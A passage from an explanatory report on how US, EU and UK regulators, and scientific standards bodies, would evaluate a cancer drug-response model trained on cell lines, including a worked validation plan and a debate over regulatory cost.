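The guidance doesn't mention drug-response models, but a model that uses gene activity would almost certainly be a medical device, because laboratories usually measure gene activity by sequencing RNA or reading light signals from a chip. Having a doctor type in the values would probably not change that. The FDA treats a simple heart-risk calculator leniently, but not if it adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. The developer would also have to describe the training data, including the use of laboratory-grown cells, well enough for a doctor to judge whether the data represent the patient.

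The January revision relaxed some rules. The FDA will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions the law does not contain. The FDA's commissioner said that the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation". The agency made them without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). On 7 January, a day after issuing the first version of the revision, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Tools that analyse a tumour's sequence remain in the device category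 despite these changes.

The rules for language models are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards. AI is also among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). These open questions would apply to a model like TxGemma if someone turned it into a tool for choosing drugs.

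### Companion diagnostics and the evidence behind them

The strictest category for a test that guides drug choice is the companion diagnostic. FDA's *Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems* (2025) defines it as a test that is essential for the safe and effective use of a drug and whose use is stipulated in the labels of both the test and the drug. In August 2011, the agency approved its first gene-based companion diagnostic for cancer, which detects the BRAF V600E mutation in melanoma and is used with vemurafenib.

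The clinical evidence for a test usually comes from the drug's own trial, most simply by using the test to choose who enters. If the trial used a different test, the developer can run a bridging study, retesting stored trial samples with the new test to check that the two tests agree.

FoundationFocus CDxBRCA LOH, a test for ovarian cancer, was supported by a bridging study. The test looks for damage left by poor DNA repair, a defect that should make a tumour more sensitive to the drug rucaparib. The developer retested samples from ARIEL3, a trial that randomly assigned patients to rucaparib or a placebo, and ran an interaction test on the results. But rucaparib delayed progression across the whole trial population, so the FDA approved it whatever the test result. Doctors may therefore use the test to inform treatment, but they can prescribe the drug without it.

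#### Lighter review, but still patients' samples

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most companion diagnostics started in class III, which requires full approval before sale. The agency is now moving many of them to class II, where a developer must show that a test is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the "special controls" for that type of test.

In August 2026 the FDA completed the move for in situ hybridisation tests, which use labelled probes to find particular gene sequences in tissue. It proposed the same for gene-based cancer tests in November 2025, and for tests that stain proteins a year later. Comments on the protein-stain proposal are due by 11 January 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests*).

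Class II tests still need data from patients. FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026) requires clinical data from well-characterised specimens that represent the people who will take the test. Developers asked to use substitute samples when patients' specimens are scarce, but the agency agreed only that suitable substitutes may supplement patients' samples in precision studies. Cell lines might therefore help to show that a measurement is repeatable, but they could not show that a prediction is correct.

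A drug-response model would also struggle to use the class II route, because there are few existing devices to which it could claim equivalence. The FDA says it would generally refuse this route to a test whose new purpose or technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A tool that ranks many drugs by patterns learned from cell lines would raise many such questions. Its developer would need either full approval or the "De Novo" route, which creates a new category for a device of low or moderate risk.

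The companion diagnostic category also suits such a tool poorly. Each companion diagnostic is tied to particular drugs, whose makers must agree to the label wording. A company such as Allarity, which has both a new drug and a score for selecting patients, could follow that path, but makers of old, cheap chemotherapy drugs have little reason to.

### Tests that a laboratory makes for itself

Many cancer tests never go through the FDA, because the laboratory that designs them also runs them. In 2024 the agency issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for these laboratory-developed tests. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025, ruling that medical device law covers manufactured products, not laboratory services. The FDA did not appeal and removed the rule from its regulations that September.

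These laboratories must still comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a federal law on laboratory quality. CLIA requires them to show that a test measures accurately and repeatably, but not that its result predicts how the patient will fare. New York State also reviews clinical validity for tests on its residents. Insurers can be stricter than regulators. MolDX, a programme that decides Medicare coverage of molecular tests in much of the country, asks for evidence of clinical utility.

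A university laboratory could probably sequence a patient's tumour, run a cell-line drug-response model on the results and report a ranking of drugs without any FDA review. But a company that sold the same software to other hospitals would need the agency's permission.

### Models that support a drug application

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft from January 2025, covers models whose output helps the agency judge a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, according to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*. It does not cover models that help doctors choose between drugs already on the market, or models that companies use only to discover new drugs.

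The draft sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it, called the context of use.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
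7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

In the draft's example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which patients can go home without hospital monitoring. The model's risk would be high on both counts. A cell-line model that decided who received a new cancer drug in a trial would carry a similar risk, because patients with low scores would miss a drug that might have helped them. The training data also have to be "fit for use", which Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* explains as relevant, representative and reliable. This would be hard to show for cell lines alone.

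The FDA's AI credibility framework is not binding and was still a draft in mid-October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also published joint principles for AI in drug development. JD Supra's *Model Behavior* notes that under these principles, drugs must still meet the usual requirements for quality, safety and efficacy.

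### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation has applied since May 2022. It asks for three kinds of evidence:

- Scientific validity links what the test measures to the patient's condition or response.
- Analytical performance covers the accuracy and repeatability of the measurement.
- Clinical performance shows that results match outcomes in the people for whom the test is meant.

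A test that predicts response to a cancer drug would normally fall in class C, the second highest of four. An independent inspection firm, called a notified body, must review it before sale. For a companion diagnostic, the notified body must also consult a medicines regulator. Class C tests already on sale under the older rules can have until the end of 2028 to comply, but a new test must comply from the start. Hospitals may make tests for their own patients under lighter conditions, which include showing that no test on the market meets the need equally well.

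The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices and diagnostics that need a notified body's review. Developers must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom doctors will use the system. Developers would probably need patient data to satisfy an inspector, though they could argue that cell lines are a legitimate starting point.

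These AI Act duties do not yet apply to medical products. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 set their start date at 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists medical devices among the products with that date. The European Commission may also limit the duties where a product law already contains equivalent ones for AI, so fewer could eventually apply to diagnostics.

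Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU law and let manufacturers self-declare compliance for most laboratory tests. The regulator also accepts tests with the EU's CE mark, and since June 2025 it has required closer monitoring of devices after sale. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. In England, a national directory lists the genomic tests that the health service pays for, so a tool could be legal to sell but unavailable to most patients.

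### Standards from scientists and guideline panels

The most relevant scientific standard grew out of the Duke affair. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine published *Evolution of Translational Omics*, a report on tests that combine many molecular measurements through a computer model. It recommends that researchers do the following before a test influences anyone's treatment:

- Confirm the model on samples that played no part in building it, and release the data and code.
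- Fix every detail of the laboratory method and the calculation, a step known as locking the model down.
- Validate the locked test in a CLIA-certified laboratory, on samples whose outcomes the staff can't see.
- Consult the FDA before a trial in which the test will direct care.

After that, researchers can study the test's utility in stored samples from a finished trial or in a new trial, whether or not the new trial uses the test to decide treatment. These are recommendations, although research funders can make them conditions of a grant. Following them would have stopped the Duke trials early, because the method changed from paper to paper and could not have been locked.

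The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) requires more evidence for AI-based biomarkers when the claims about them are more novel. Software that automatically counts a known marker needs the least evidence. Software that infers a known marker from other data, such as a mutation from a biopsy slide, must agree closely with the standard test. A new marker that forecasts outcomes needs clinical data, and ideally a randomised trial if its developers claim that it predicts benefit from one treatment over another, as developers of drug-response models do.

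ESMO also has a scale, ESCAT, that ranks pairings of a genetic alteration with a drug. Tier I pairings are ready for routine use because clinical trials have shown a benefit. Pairings with only laboratory or computational support are in tier IV, which doctors should not use to choose treatment outside research. ESCAT does not cover scores that combine many genes, but a drug ranking based only on cell lines would have tier IV support.

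Four further standards deal with how researchers report and judge studies:

- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. It asks about the patients, sample size, missing data, calibration and fairness, and whether others can get the data and code.
- **PROBAST+AI** (2025) helps readers to judge such papers. It covers the participants, inputs, outcomes and analysis, and separates flaws in building a model from flaws in testing it.
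- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI tool on real patients. It asks how they used it, when they overruled it and what went wrong.
- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. They include the exact version of the software, how staff handled poor-quality inputs, and an analysis of errors.

All four are voluntary, though many journals ask authors to follow the reporting checklists. A paper can satisfy TRIPOD+AI and still describe a useless model, because the checklist only makes the weakness visible. Few of the patient tests described in earlier sections report calibration, so most would fall short of TRIPOD+AI on that item alone.

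### Six steps for an imagined tool

Suppose a company trains a model on cell lines to rank five chemotherapy drugs for patients with advanced breast cancer: paclitaxel, vinorelbine, eribulin, gemcitabine and capecitabine. Doctors often give such drugs one at a time, and guidelines leave much of the choice to them. The model uses the activity of 1,000 genes, which a laboratory measures by sequencing RNA from a biopsy.

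| Step | United States | European Union | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable measurement | Required by the FDA for a device and by CLIA for a laboratory's own test | Required | Institute of Medicine |
| Locked model | Device makers need a new filing or a pre-agreed plan for major changes | The notified body must approve major changes | Institute of Medicine asks for a full lock before validation |
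| External validation for each drug | Clinical data required for a device, but not under CLIA | Clinical performance data required | Institute of Medicine, ESMO; TRIPOD+AI for reporting |
| Silent prospective run | Not required | Not required | Institute of Medicine, as one option |
| Trial of utility | Not generally required | Not generally required | ESMO, guideline panels, some insurers |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of harm required for a device | Required, with more duties from August 2028 | – |

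#### Reliable measurement

The laboratory would test the same tumours several times, with different staff, machines and batches of reagent. For in situ hybridisation tests, the FDA asks for repeats on samples near the cutoff, where a small variation can change the result. This was a weakness in S1314, where some scores crossed the cutoff on a repeat test.

A tool that ranks drugs has to produce a stable order when the test is repeated. Suppose two drugs' scores differ by 0.5, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the two drugs swap places in roughly one run in four. Hospitals tend to preserve biopsies in formalin and wax, which breaks up RNA, while drug screens profile fresh cells, so the company would also need to validate the measurement on preserved tissue.

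#### A locked model

Locking covers the data correction as well as the model's weights. If the company uses ComBat to align patient data with cell-line data, the correction depends on which patients are in the batch, so the same tumour could get a different ranking in a different batch. The company would have to fix the reference values in advance and apply them to every new patient.

US law lets the developer of a locked model submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the developer will test them. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new filing for each one.

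#### External validation for each drug

Next the company would apply the locked tool to patients from hospitals whose data were not used to develop it. Each drug needs its own patients, because a good result for paclitaxel is no evidence about vinorelbine. With 100 patients on a drug, 20 of them responders, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.84. With 400 patients and the same response rate, the interval narrows to about 0.63 to 0.77. Testing all five drugs at that size would take 2,000 patients.

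The body converts capecitabine into fluorouracil, so the training data would have to come from fluorouracil screens, and only testing in patients can show whether the substitution works. For every drug, the tool should also have to beat a prediction based on the breast cancer subtype, which the oncologist already knows. To show that the tool can choose between drugs, the company would need stored samples from trials that randomly assigned patients to those drugs.

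#### A silent prospective run

In a silent run, the tool makes predictions for new patients as they arrive, but their doctors don't see the predictions. The company records each one before treatment starts, so nobody can adjust the method afterwards. The company also learns how many biopsies contain enough tissue and whether results arrive before treatment has to begin.

Neither US nor EU regulators require this step, and they can accept evidence from stored samples instead. It is still worth its low cost because it would show how often the tool's first choice differs from the doctor's, and that rate determines how large a later trial has to be.

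#### A trial of utility

The law governs how the company runs such a trial but generally doesn't require it to run one. In the United States, if a wrong result could seriously harm patients, the company needs an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a study. In the EU, a study in which an unapproved test guides treatment also needs authorisation. The company could start with a few clinicians and report the results under the DECIDE-AI guideline, then randomise only the patients for whom the tool and the doctor disagree.

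A developer that skipped the trial might still be able to sell the tool, but it would have little evidence to offer a guideline panel, and oncologists who follow guidelines would have no reason to order the test.

#### Monitoring after release

Device makers have to report serious harm and recall faulty products. The EU also expects them to keep collecting performance data, and the AI Act will require a monitoring plan specific to AI. A laboratory offering its own test has lighter duties, mainly regular checks of its measurements.

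Monitoring a treatment-choice tool misses some of its errors because doctors see the outcome only of the drug they gave. If the tool wrongly ranks eribulin last for a patient, the patient doesn't get it and the error goes unnoticed. The company could keep randomising a small share of patients after the tool's release, or at least follow those whose doctors overruled it.

### Whether the demands are too heavy

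Critics of these rules point first to cost. Gayed, an investment writer, calculates that the filing fee for full approval of a device is $636,732 in fiscal 2027, against $28,653 for the class II route. He considers the fee the smallest part of the burden. The FDA aims to decide within 285 calendar days for full approval and 112 for class II. The 22 protein-staining tests it approved over 28 years also needed about 270 follow-on filings. Only large companies can easily bear this burden, so patients get fewer tests. The College of American Pathologists supports lighter classification of gene-based tests because it would broaden access, according to its *FDA moves to reclassify diagnostic tests*.

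The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument about AI in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warning that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a regulatory system, separate from the one for commercial devices, for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves.

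Two further objections apply to drug-response models in particular. A trial can take five years, by which time developers have replaced the model several times. The models are also held to a higher standard than existing practice, since molecular tumour boards already recommend drugs on thin evidence and doctors may legally prescribe drugs outside their approved uses. A patient who has run out of options could reasonably question that difference.

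Defenders of the rules can reply that the most expensive requirement, a trial of whether the tool helps patients, is mostly not a legal one, and that the cheaper early steps can weed out weak tools before anyone pays for the later ones. Delay harms patients only if the tool works, and neither of the cell-line scores in the S1314 trial significantly predicted response.

The FDA's safety record for existing tests is weaker evidence for lighter regulation of new models than it appears. Gayed cites 48 reports of problems with the protein stains since 1998 and no recall in the most serious category, and the FDA found 147 reports for the gene-based tests. But most of these tests look for a specific marker that a drug trial had already linked to benefit. The reports also cover only failures that somebody notices, and a cancer that grows on the wrong drug looks like an ordinary treatment failure.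 At Duke, the problems came to light because two statisticians examined data files, not because of reports of harm to patients.

The complaint about a double standard is fair, but it is as much a reason to gather better evidence on tumour boards as to loosen the rules on software. A lower bar makes sense for patients with no standard options left, provided they receive the drug in a study that records their outcomes. The complaint about obsolete models is strongest for tools that have passed validation in patients, whose developers could then update them under a plan agreed in advance without repeating every step. Models trained and tested only on cell lines have no patient validation to build on.
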